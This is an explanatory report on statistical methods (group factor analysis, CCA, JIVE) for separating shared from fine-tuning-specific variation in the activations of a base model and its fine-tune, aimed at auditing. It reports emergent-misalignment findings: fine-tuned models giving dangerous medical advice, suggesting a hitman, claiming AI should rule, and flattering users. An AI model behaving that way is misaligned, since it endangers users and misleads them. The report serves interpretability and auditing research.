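# Separating shared from model-specific variation when comparing a fine-tuned model with its base: group factor analysis and related methods

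## What is compared, and what counts as a behaviour-specific direction

Group factor analysis is a statistical method for data that come in matched blocks, such as two questionnaires filled in by the same people. It models the data in all the blocks using a smaller set of unobserved variables, called factors, and estimates which factors affect several blocks and which affect only one. Klami, Virtanen and colleagues (2014) set out the general problem in *Group Factor Analysis* and demonstrated the method on brain imaging and drug response data.

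When these methods are applied to language models, one block contains a model's internal states before fine-tuning and the other contains its internal states afterwards, both on the same text. Factors that affect only the second block may reflect what the model learned from fine-tuning. Such comparisons are a form of model diffing, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms.

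### Two models reading the same text

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it passes a vector of d numbers up through a stack of layers. The width d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to take two models from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). The vector at a given layer is the token's activation there. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out, leaving aside some rescaling, as

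activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output.

The activation is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a new and usually much smaller data set. It can update every weight, or it can freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones (LoRA). Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used LoRA on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and after 397 training steps the model misbehaved badly. "Base model" means the model that fine-tuning started from, which is often, as in that case, a chat model that has already gone through several rounds of training.

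A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base's vocabulary, so both models split a given text into the same tokens. An investigator can therefore run a fixed text through both models and, for every token, store the activation a from the base model and the activation b from the fine-tuned one at the same layer. Because the input is identical, any difference between a and b comes from the weights. If each model wrote its own reply instead, the replies would diverge after a few words and the activations would no longer match token for token. With a fixed text, N tokens give two tables of N rows and d columns whose rows correspond one to one, which is the form of data group factor analysis takes.

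The columns also correspond, because a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base. Two models trained separately may represent the same thing along unrelated directions. No operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, as Barez and colleagues explain. One could therefore rotate every activation, adjust the weights that read and write them, and get a model with the same behaviour. In fine-tuning, however, a equals b on every token before the first training step, and the training loss does not directly favour a rotation of the whole space, since such a rotation would leave the loss unchanged.

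Measurements partly support this. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.96 at all three layers examined. But a cosine of 0.96 is still an angle of about 16 degrees, and for two vectors of equal length it leaves a difference 28% as long as either of them. When Chopra rewrote the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions, the similarity of the resulting codes fell as low as 0.557. The two coordinate systems are therefore close enough to compare directly, but particular directions inside them may still have rotated.

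### A model that gives bad medical advice

Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on conversations in which the assistant gives wrong medical advice. In one such conversation, shown in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product is told that the child should drink vinegar if the product was bleach. The fine-tuned model learns to give such advice, but it also misbehaves on questions unrelated to medicine. Models with this kind of narrow training have recommended a hitman to a user fed up with a husband and declared that AI should rule the world. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and report that up to 40% of answers were misaligned in models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Haseeb and Tahir found that 26.8% of their medical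 model's 1,344 answers to questions outside the training domain were misaligned.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 health questions, paired them with either correct or incorrect answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each version. The model became broadly misaligned only when the answers were incorrect, so fine-tuning on medical text does not by itself have this effect.

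Training can also cause the narrow fault with much less of the broad one. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model first trained with reinforcement learning on beneficial traits still became worse at health questions after training on bad medical advice, but its scores on wider alignment tests dropped much less than those of a model without the earlier training. "The behaviour" is therefore ambiguous in this example. Training may have changed how much the model talks about medicine, the tone of its answers, its willingness to give false medical advice, and its conduct in general, and a direction could correspond to any one of these.

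### What an auditor wants from the comparison

Suppose an auditor receives the two models but no training data. Questioning the fine-tuned model reveals only what the auditor thinks to ask about. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent put up to five prompts to both models and then guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on bad medical advice, its guesses averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agents that asked no questions and saw only readings of activation differences scored between 2.00 and 2.93, depending on the method. The gap was far wider for a model trained on risky financial advice, where the questioning agent scored 1.93 and the best activation-based method scored 4.73. Activation differences therefore contain information that a handful of questions misses,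 although even the best score in the medical case was too low to count as a successful audit.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) make a general case for model diffing. They argue that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many troubling behaviours also appear during fine-tuning. Their example is a ChatGPT update released by OpenAI that flattered users to an absurd degree. Comparing it with the previous model might have caught the problem. They add that base models can probably show such behaviours too, and that fine-tuning may change how often they appear and what triggers them rather than introduce them.

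A description of the change ("this model has seen a lot of bad medical advice") would help the auditor, but a direction in activation space that controls the behaviour would be more useful. Adding this direction to the base model's activations would bring out the bad advice, and removing it from the fine-tuned model's activations would stop it, while grammar, arithmetic and ordinary medical knowledge would stay the same. A *behaviour-specific direction* is one that fine-tuning put to a new use and that turns the trained behaviour on when added and off when removed, with little other effect.

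The existence of such directions is an assumption. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a fixed direction. Projecting an activation onto that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues review the evidence and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

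### Variance, factors, scores and loadings

We can define the statistical terms with an invented example that has three tokens and two coordinates. In it, both models process "Take aspirin daily" and produce the following activations.

| Token | Base activation a | Fine-tuned activation b | Score on factor 1 | Score on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | (7, 1) | (7, 3) | 1 | −1 |
| aspirin | (5, 1) | (5, 6) | 0 | 2 |
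| daily | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | (5, 1) | (5, 4) | 0 | 0 |

The *variance* of a coordinate is its squared deviation from its mean, averaged over the tokens. The base model's first coordinate deviates from its mean by 2, 0 and −2, so its variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. The base model's second coordinate is always 1, so its variance is zero. In the fine-tuned model, the second coordinate deviates from its mean by −1, 2 and −1, so its variance is 2.

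*Covariance* measures whether two numbers move together. It is the average, over tokens, of the product of their deviations from their means. The first coordinates of the two models have a covariance of about 2.7 because they rise and fall together. The covariance between the base model's first coordinate and the fine-tuned model's second is (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0. No linear function of the base model's activations helps predict the fine-tuned model's second coordinate.

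Two factors account for all of this. A factor's *score* is the value it takes on a token, and its *loading* is the vector that converts the score into activation, with a separate loading for each model. Factor 1 has the loading (2, 0) in both models, so it is shared. Factor 2 has the loading (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned one, so it is specific to the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned activation on "aspirin" is the mean (5, 4), plus 0 times (2, 0), plus 2 times (0, 1), which gives (5, 6). Doubling a factor's scores and halving its loadings would give the same activations, so the scale is a convention.

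The factors in the example lie along the coordinate axes, but in a real model they generally would not. A direction is then a unit vector u with nonzero entries in many coordinates. The projection of b on u is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and the variance along u is the variance of that projection over the tokens.

### Three claims about a direction

Factor 2 peaks on the name of a drug, and the base model has nothing like it. Three claims about its direction are easy to confuse: that it *varies only* in the fine-tuned model, that it *changed* during fine-tuning, and that it *produces* the bad advice.

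Fine-tuning can change a model's activations along a direction without adding variance there. In the table, the second coordinate is on average 3 higher in the fine-tuned model than in the base. If that were the only difference, and b were (7, 4), (5, 4) and (3, 4), fine-tuning would have moved every activation along the second coordinate, perhaps with large effects on what the model writes, but the variance there would still be zero. A change that is the same on every token is called a constant shift. Fine-tuning can also strengthen a direction the two models share. If the fine-tuned model's loading on factor 1 grew from (2, 0) to (4, 0), the factor's contribution to its activations would double, but the factor would still be shared.

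The best-known direction behind emergent misalignment seems to be an existing one that fine-tuning strengthened. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training data, with no bad-advice model involved, then looked for dictionary directions that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding one of these, which they named "toxic persona", to the activations made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because this direction was already available in the original model, a search restricted to what varies only in the fine-tuned model could miss it, even though it changed in fine-tuning and produces the behaviour.

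A claim that a direction varies only in the fine-tuned model always applies to a particular sample of tokens. A direction that the base model uses for villains in novels may barely vary while that model answers questions about aspirin. In a sample of such questions, the direction could appear to vary only in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues found a related problem with crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on two models at once. Most of the 3,176 units that a standard crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone were also present in the base model.

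New variation may also have no effect on behaviour. Factor 2 might track the chatty tone of the training answers, or the mention of drugs, and a model fine-tuned on *correct* medical advice might acquire the same factor. When Dumas and colleagues compared a base and a chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they saw hints that part of the activation difference was noise that didn't affect behaviour. Even a direction built to separate bad answers from good ones may capture other differences between them. Haseeb and Tahir built one by averaging the activation difference between misaligned and aligned answers over 50 prompts, and warned that it may also encode content or style. To test whether it affected behaviour, they added it to the model's activations as it ran, and misaligned answers from the medical fine-tune rose from 12 in 20 to 17 in 20. This is the right kind of test, but 20 answers is a small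 sample.

Group factor analysis addresses the claim about variation, but the auditor wants the claim about production. Klami and colleagues wanted to study the relationships between blocks, and used the factors private to one block to absorb everything else; in their words, these factors "play the role of residual noise". Even so, a trained behaviour may well appear among the fine-tuned model's specific factors. But the two tables of activations don't record what either model went on to write, so analysing them alone cannot establish that a specific factor produces the bad advice.

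## How group factor analysis separates shared from specific factors

Group factor analysis describes the activations of both models as weighted sums of the same hidden scores, plus noise. The weights, called loadings, are chosen to reproduce how the activations vary within each model and how they vary together. A prior pushes all of a factor's loadings for a model towards zero, so a factor is shared if it keeps substantial loadings for both models and specific if it keeps them for only one.

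### The model

Let a and b stand for the deviations of a token's two activations from their means. For two groups, the model set out by Klami and colleagues is

a = W_a z + noise

b = W_b z + noise.

z is the token's list of K scores, one per factor. W_a is a d × K matrix whose k-th column is the loading of factor k in the base model, and W_b holds the loadings for the fine-tuned model. Both equations contain the same z, so the tokens have to match row for row. The scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The noise is normal and independent across coordinates and models, with variance σ_a² for every coordinate of a and σ_b² for every coordinate of b.

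These assumptions fix the covariances (ᵀ turns columns into rows, and I is the identity matrix):

covariance within a = W_a W_aᵀ + σ_a² I

covariance within b = W_b W_bᵀ + σ_b² I

covariance between a and b = W_a W_bᵀ.

The last line has no noise term because the noise is independent between the two models. A factor contributes to that line only if both of its loadings are non-zero, so the shared factors must account for all the covariation between the models. Specific factors can only describe variation within one model.

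Ordinary factor analysis gives each variable its own noise variance, so variation specific to one variable counts as noise, and the factors describe relationships between variables. In group factor analysis, the shared factors describe relationships between groups of variables, which leaves the variation specific to each group. That variation can be highly structured, with hundreds of coordinates moving together, and independent noise cannot describe it. *Bayesian Group Factor Analysis* (Virtanen, Klami and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method and handled this variation by adding factors that belong to only one group. This is in effect a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, inside each group.

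Giving all of a model's coordinates the same noise variance suits the residual stream, where no operation singles out individual coordinates. Rotating the model's activations then rotates its loadings in the same way and leaves the rest of the fit unchanged. Ordinary factor analysis lacks this property because it fits a separate noise variance for each coordinate.

### A worked example

Take two coordinates per model and two factors. The loadings and noise variance below are invented.

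| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of factor 1 (shared) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Loading of factor 2 (specific) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Noise variance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance of first coordinate | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Variance of second coordinate | 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

The coordinates within each model are uncorrelated, so each model's covariance matrix is diagonal, with diagonal entries (1.1, 0.1) for the base model and (1.1, 0.35) for the fine-tuned one. The covariance matrix between the models is also diagonal, with entries (1, 0), because only the first coordinates are correlated across the models.

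We can compare this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. CCA finds a weighted sum of the coordinates of a and a weighted sum of the coordinates of b that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Here the first pair consists of the first coordinates of a and b. Their correlation is 1/√(1.1 × 1.1), or about 0.91, and it is below 1 only because of the noise. The second coordinates are uncorrelated.

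That zero would be the same if the fine-tuned model's second coordinate contained only noise, because CCA divides out the variances and its output doesn't reflect the rise from 0.1 to 0.35. Group factor analysis has to account for the rise, and noise alone can't explain it. If it did, the fine-tuned model's noise variance would be 0.35 in both coordinates, leaving a variance of 0.75 for the shared factor in the first coordinate. To keep a covariance of 1 between the models, the squared loading in the base model would then have to be 1/0.75, or 1.33, but the base model's first coordinate has a total variance of only 1.1. Group factor analysis therefore needs a second factor with no loading in the base model.

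The specific factor in this example accounts for 0.25 of the fine-tuned model's total variance of 1.45, or 17%. Its share may well be much smaller in a real model, given the high cosine similarities Chopra measured between activations before and after fine-tuning. However, a large mean common to all tokens can raise these similarities.

### The prior that removes loadings

Group factor analysis infers which factors are shared from the data, so the investigator doesn't have to specify them. Every factor starts with a loading in both models, which are the two groups, and a prior called automatic relevance determination removes the loadings that the data do not support. Each entry of factor k's loading in group m has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/α. Each combination of factor and group has its own α, so two models and K factors have 2K of them. A very large α holds all the entries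 of a loading close to zero, so a factor can drop out of one model while remaining in the other.

The α values come from the data too. Their own prior is almost flat (a gamma distribution with both parameters set to 10⁻¹⁴), and the fitting procedure updates each of them as

α = D_m / (expected squared length of the loading),

where D_m is the number of variables in group m. This is one divided by the average squared entry. In the example, the shared factor's loadings have squared length 1, so α settles near 2/1 = 2 in both models. The specific factor's loading in the fine-tuned model has squared length 0.25, and its α settles near 2/0.25 = 8.

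The missing loading in the base model behaves differently. A simplified calculation, which is not from the papers, shows how. Suppose that there are 1,000 tokens, that we know the scores, and that the estimated loading is exactly zero. Its expected squared length is still positive, because each entry remains uncertain. The variance of an entry is 1/(N/σ² + α), which is 1/(10,000 + α) here. Putting two such entries into the update gives

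new α = 2 / (2/(10,000 + old α)) = 10,000 + old α.

α starts at 1, rises to 10,001, then 20,001, then 30,001, and keeps growing. Each round tightens the prior around zero, which lowers the expected squared length and so raises α again.

In a real sample the estimated loading is never exactly zero. At a stable solution of the same equations, α is finite only if the average squared entry of the unpenalised estimate exceeds σ²/N, which is 0.0001 in the example. But chance alone produces an average squared entry of σ²/N when the true loading is zero. A loading whose true value is zero can therefore keep a tiny nonzero estimate and an α in the thousands, so investigators apply a cut-off to α. Klami and colleagues counted a factor as active in a group when α was below 10 in one simulation and below 100 in their drug data, and they report that their main results did not depend much on the exact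 cut-off.

### Fitting the model

The scores and the loadings are both unknown, and each is easy to estimate only when the other is known, so the fitting algorithm alternates between them. It is a variational method, meaning it replaces the exact posterior distribution with a simpler one, here a product of separate distributions for the scores, the loadings, the α values and the noise. It adjusts these in turn to raise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. The investigator first chooses a generous number of factors and random starting values. Each round then goes as follows.

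1. Remove any factor whose mean squared score has fallen below 10⁻⁷.
2. Update the loadings by regressing every coordinate of a and b on the current scores. This is a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, and a larger α shrinks them more.
3. Update every token's scores from its two activations, giving more weight to the model with less noise.
4. Update each α from the new loadings with the formula above.
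5. Update each group's noise variance from what the factors leave unexplained.

The rounds continue until the bound stops improving.

Step 3 is easy to check by hand. Suppose the loadings in the example are known and one token has a = (1.0, 0.1) and b = (1.1, 0.7). The shared score uses the first coordinate from both models, weighted by the inverse noise variance of 10, and equals (10 × 1.0 + 10 × 1.1) / (1 + 10 + 10) = 1. The specific score uses only the fine-tuned model's second coordinate, which has a loading of 0.5, and equals (10 × 0.5 × 0.7) / (1 + 10 × 0.5²) = 1. The remaining variance is 1/21 ≈ 0.05 for the shared score and 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29 for the specific score. The specific score is less certain because only one model carries information about it and its loading is smaller.

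These updates can get stuck on mixtures of factors. In the example, replacing the two scores with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, changes the base model's loadings to (0.71, 0) for both new factors and the fine-tuned model's to (0.71, 0.35) and (0.71, −0.35). The covariances stay the same, but both factors now look shared. Only the prior distinguishes the two descriptions, by favouring the one in which a model's loadings on one factor are all zero. Virtanen and colleagues therefore added a step between rounds of updates that searches over all such linear mixtures for the one with the highest bound. They describe it as necessary for reaching the right pattern of zeros and as the most computationally demanding part of the method. Klami and colleagues ran their first simulation from 10 random starts and kept the solution with the best bound.

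The computation in each round grows in proportion to the number of variables and samples, but with the cube of the number of factors. Klami and colleagues consider the method practical for at most hundreds of factors. Their drug data had 3,172 variables and 684 samples, and they started with 400 factors. Comparing the 4,096-wide residual streams of a base model and its fine-tuned version would involve 8,192 variables, and a few million tokens are easy to collect as samples. The number of factors is the more serious limit, because going from 400 to 4,000 would multiply the cubic part of the computation by a thousand. Aalto University's *CCAGFA* is an R implementation of the method.

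The product form of the approximation can also cause errors, because it treats the unknowns as independent. Yang and Koeppl (2018) warn in *Collapsed Variational Inference for Nonparametric Bayesian Group Factor Analysis* that this can give very inaccurate results when the unknowns depend closely on one another, and that group factor analysis is especially prone to the problem. They averaged over some of the unknowns before making the approximation, which weakens the dependence between the rest. Their version also infers the number of factors from the data.

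### Related models

The two-group case predates the term "group factor analysis". L. R. Tucker's inter-battery factor analysis of 1958 modelled two batteries of psychological tests taken by the same people, with some factors common to both batteries and others confined to one. Klami and colleagues state that their model with two groups is equivalent to this and to a Bayesian form of CCA. For a base and a fine-tuned model, group factor analysis therefore amounts to CCA that also explicitly models the variation the two models don't share.

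Standard CCA does not model specific factors, but it can also result from training methods that align learned concepts across two networks. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) proved that two of the main training objectives for these methods lead to encoders that perform CCA if the encoders and decoders are linear.

Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, measured the errors that arise when a model does not account for specific factors. They simulated pairs of data sets in which they knew whether a signal was shared, specific to one set, or due to a batch effect (a technical artefact of how samples were collected). They fitted several models to each pair, then used a fixed procedure to classify the signal from each fitted representation. With CCA,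 the procedure never recognised a specific signal as specific. The rate at which it wrongly classified a signal as shared rose from 1% for the weakest signals to 24% for the strongest. This rate also rose with sample size, because more data made a signal easier to detect but did not help the procedure determine whether it was shared or specific.

The same study included a simplified version of JIVE (joint and individual variation explained), which models shared and specific variation separately. With this version, the procedure recognised specific signals in 92–96% of cases once they were moderately strong, and it almost never mislabelled signals as shared. It was much worse at identifying batch effects, which it labelled correctly in at most 45% of cases with either method. Separating shared from specific variation evidently isn't enough to determine whether a signal is an artefact.

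JIVE writes each data block as a joint part, an individual part and a residual. *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings* (Wang and Li, 2020) describes a simple way to fit it: stack the blocks and take the strongest components as the joint part, subtract this, take the strongest remaining components of each block as its individual part, and alternate between the two estimates until the residual stops changing. The joint parts have common scores but can be much stronger in one block than in the other, as *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2015) points out. Group factor analysis has the same structure, but JIVE uses fixed numbers of joint and individual components, which the investigator sets beforehand with a separate test, and requires the individual scores to be uncorrelated with the joint ones. In group factor analysis, the prior handles both the number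 of components and the correlation between scores.

Multi-study factor analysis sounds like the same method but shares something else. It is for studies that measure the same variables on different samples, such as the same genes in different groups of patients. *Multi-study Factor Analysis* (2016) introduced it to separate signals that recur across studies from those confined to one. In the notation of *Fast Variational Inference for Bayesian Factor Analysis in Single and Multi-Study Settings* (2023), a sample x from study s is

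x = Φ f + Λ_s l + noise,

where Φ holds loadings common to all studies, Λ_s holds the loadings of study s alone, and f and l are the sample's own scores. A shared factor here has the same *loading* in every study. In group factor analysis it has the same *scores* in every group, and its loadings may differ. Work on the multi-study model continues, and *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) extends it to non-linear relationships.

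A base model and its fine-tuned version have matching tokens and matching coordinates, so either group factor analysis or multi-study factor analysis could be run on them, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose fine-tuning changed factor 1's loading from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but left its scores unchanged. Group factor analysis would yield one shared factor, since the two models still vary together across tokens. Multi-study factor analysis would yield two specific factors, since the models now use different directions. If the fine-tuned model instead kept the direction (1, 0) but used it on an unrelated set of tokens, multi-study factor analysis would yield one shared factor and group factor analysis would yield two specific ones. Multi-study factor analysis also doesn't need both models to read the same text, so an investigator could let each model write its own replies.

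### How well the method recovers known factors

The evidence that group factor analysis finds the right factors comes mostly from simulations, where the true factors are known. Virtanen and colleagues generated 10 data sets, with 72 variables in total, from 24 factors of various kinds. Their method recovered the loadings more accurately than three forms of ordinary factor analysis at every sample size, and the alternatives did not find the correct solution even with more data. They then used 100 samples and varied the number of groups, each with 10 variables. The method correctly identified the pattern of sharing with fewer than 60 groups, but began to make errors as the number of groups approached the number of samples.

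Klami and colleagues generated 100 samples of 30 variables, split into three groups, from seven factors: one for each single group, one for each pair of groups and one for all three. Group factor analysis recovered this structure. On the same data, multiple-battery factor analysis, which extends Tucker's method to more groups but lets a factor belong only to one group or to all of them, wrongly linked each two-group factor to the third group. A non-Bayesian method based on a group penalty matched group factor analysis, but only after its cut-off was tuned by hand.

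It is still common for group factor models to require that each factor belong either to all groups or to only one. *One-step group factor analysis via penalized least squares* (2026), for instance, uses "global" factors for all groups and "local" factors for one. This restriction does no harm when comparing a single base model with a single fine-tuned model, because two groups allow no other kind of sharing. It would matter if a control fine-tune were added as a third group, because two of the three groups could then share a factor that the third lacks.

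A second simulation in the 2014 paper had up to 100 groups of seven variables each, only 30 samples, and 18 true factors. With 100 groups, each true factor was active in 50 of them. The prior described above, which treats every α as independent, split real factors into several pieces. It produced 40 factors, many of them active in only 5 to 40 groups. The paper introduced a prior that links the α values, so that estimates for one group also use information from groups with similar patterns of factors. This prior recovered the 18 factors almost exactly. With few groups the two priors performed about equally well, so the simpler one is nearly as good for comparing two models.

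These simulated data came from the model being tested, with normal scores, exact zeros and few factors. On real data, Klami and colleagues mainly judged accuracy by predicting one group of variables from the others, in brain scans and in the drug data. A factor specific to the predicted group cannot contribute to this prediction, because the other groups contain no information about its scores. Good results therefore support the shared factors but provide little evidence about the specific ones, which an auditor would want.

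Interpreting specific factors in real data has also been difficult. Virtanen and colleagues analysed brain scans from people who experienced the same pieces of music in seven versions. Some of the factors linking several versions had clear meanings. For example, one appeared only in the two versions in which someone recited the lyrics. They took the many factors specific to one version as a sign of "a lot of noise in the data". In their analysis of drug responses in three types of cancer cell, they wrote that factors specific to one cell type might be biological noise or real effects on that cancer. Someone with a list of factors specific to a fine-tuned model would face the same uncertainty.

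### Uses on neural network activations

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published work that fits group factor analysis to the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version. It is therefore untested whether the specific factors would include the direction behind a trained behaviour. Several studies have applied closely related methods to neural networks, but these networks were trained separately.

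The closest work in method is Wang and Li's use of JIVE on word embeddings, which are learned vectors that represent words. They matched the vectors by word, much as an auditor would match activations by token. In one comparison, they used Word2Vec embeddings trained on Google News and on tweets. The joint part accounted for 82.1% of the variation in the news embeddings and 72.5% in the Twitter ones, and the individual parts accounted for 14.0% and 22.0%. As a check, they also paired 100-dimensional fastText embeddings with 200-dimensional ones. Nearly all the variation in the narrower set was joint, while 15.2% of the variation in the wider set was individual. These percentages measure how much of the variation is individual, and an embedding trained from scratch has far more freedom to differ from another than a fine-tuned model has to differ from its base.

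Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, fitted a model with common scores and one rotation-like map per network, but no specific factors. They applied it to 40 image classifiers, ten for each combination of two designs and two data sets. In the last layer of the simpler design, the common scores explained 91% of the variance on one data set and 89% on the other. They explained less in early layers and in the larger design. Because the model has no specific factors, it cannot show whether the unexplained variance comes from structured differences between networks or from noise.

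Factor analysis has been applied to language models one model at a time. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fitted a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own mean and loadings. Group factor analysis uses a single set of loadings for all tokens. If activations vary along different directions in different regions, it would need many factors, and the computation required for fitting rises steeply with the number of factors. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) separates joint from individual structure in the small sets of weights added when fine-tuning a model on several tasks, not in activations.

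Most recent work that compares networks uses sparse dictionaries instead of group factor analysis. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) trained one shared dictionary and several private ones on three image models. The shared dictionary alone reconstructed 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. The training objective favors reconstruction from the shared dictionary, which accounts for part of that dictionary's larger contribution. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models and scored each latent by how many of the models use it, from 1 (only one model) to 4 (all four equally).

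*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also uses a sparse dictionary, and it compares a base model with its own fine-tune, which is the pair that concerns an auditor. Each latent has one decoder vector per model, which corresponds to a loading. The method divides the length of the base model's vector by the sum of the two vectors' lengths. A ratio near 0.5 means the latent is shared, and a ratio near 0 means it is specific to the fine-tuned model. In the worked example above, the same ratio computed from the loadings would be 0.5 for factor 1 and 0 for factor 2.

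## Choosing the text, the layer and the centring

Group factor analysis can only find variation that the two tables of activations contain. Much of the result therefore depends on choices the investigator makes before fitting, including which text to run through the models, which layer and tokens to keep, and how to scale and centre the activations.

### The text, and who wrote the replies

Generic web text covers many topics, so it suits an auditor with no particular suspicion. But few of its tokens concern medicine, so a change that occurs only in medical conversations will add little variance to the sample. Prompts that elicit the bad advice give the change more weight, but choosing them requires a guess about what the model learned. If every text elicits the bad advice, the change may also be too uniform to count as variation. Ordinary chat is a compromise, because it has the format in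 which the model gives advice but doesn't presuppose the subject.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues expected fine-tuning to shift activations most on text from the training domain. They measured the shift in models that had learned to hide a secret word in a game, using both game prompts and neutral ones. On their scale, the median shift on game prompts was 0.720 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.516 for Gemma-3-27B, so similar training can shift different models by quite different amounts. It makes sense to measure the shift on several kinds of text before choosing one.

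With chat prompts, the results can also depend on which model writes the replies. Suppose both models process bad advice written by the fine-tuned model. The base model may well represent the advice as dangerous, and if it does, a factor for dangerous advice would be shared. If both models instead process the base model's sensible replies, the text is unlike what the fine-tuned model would usually write, and its tendency to give bad advice may leave little trace in its activations. Including replies from both models guards against either problem.

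Another approach compares only what the models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that feeds each model's replies to a third model and looks for sparse-autoencoder features that are active more often on one model's replies. The third model also receives the prompt, because the meaning of "yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. For the same reason, the input should include the prompt when collecting activations for group factor analysis, even if the investigator keeps only the rows for reply tokens.

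The comparison can also be done without replies. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, where they expect the model's state to reflect the kind of reply it will give. This avoids having to decide whose replies to use, but it yields only one row per prompt. With two models of width 4,096, 500 prompts would give 500 rows and 8,192 columns.

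### The layer and the token positions

The best layer depends on how the investigator will use the result. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, trained two small models on false facts and examined the average activation difference at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the models' depth. When they translated the difference into tokens, the share of tokens related to the training data rose with depth and was highest at the last layer. When they added the difference to the activations as the model ran, the output resembled the training data most at the middle layer and less at deeper layers.

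*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models after the last layer, using the scores (logits) they assign to every possible next token. It can factorise the differences into clusters of tokens, each corresponding to a separate change. This helps describe what fine-tuning did, but it doesn't directly give a direction to add or remove halfway through the model. The middle layer is a sensible default for finding such a direction, and running the analysis at one or two other depths shows how much the results depend on the layer.

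Token position also matters. Tokens near the start of a text have little context, so changes that depend on the subject of a conversation can hardly appear there, but changes that are present regardless of context can appear with less other variation around them. Factor analysis needs many varied rows, so most of its sample should come from later positions.

### The first token

The first token needs separate treatment. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied "massive activations", in which a few coordinates take values far above normal, often by several orders of magnitude, on a small number of tokens. One or two early blocks add these values to the residual stream, and late blocks cancel them. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, they appear in layers 4 and 5 and disappear in layers 27 and 28, so the middle layers contain them.

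Such spikes often occur at the beginning-of-sequence token that many models place at the start of each text. A token receives information only from earlier tokens, so this one has the same activation in every text, as *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) points out. Including it therefore adds an identical row to the data for each text.

A large activation on the first token can dominate the shared variance. Suppose that each text has 100 tokens and that the activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1 on ordinary tokens. In both models, one coordinate equals 1,000 on the first token. Over the whole sample, this spike adds a variance of about 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, compared with 4,096 from everything else. A shared factor that only marked the first token would therefore account for 71% of the total variance, and any percentage of "shared variance"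 would mostly measure the spike.

It is better to keep the special token in the input and drop its row afterwards, along with the rows of any other tokens whose activations are extremely long. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that all the Gemma models tested predict text less well without the token. It also reports that leaving the token out removed the spikes in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but only made them smaller in the Gemma 3 models. Minder, Slocum and colleagues ignored the first three tokens when they calculated the typical length of an activation.

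### Scaling

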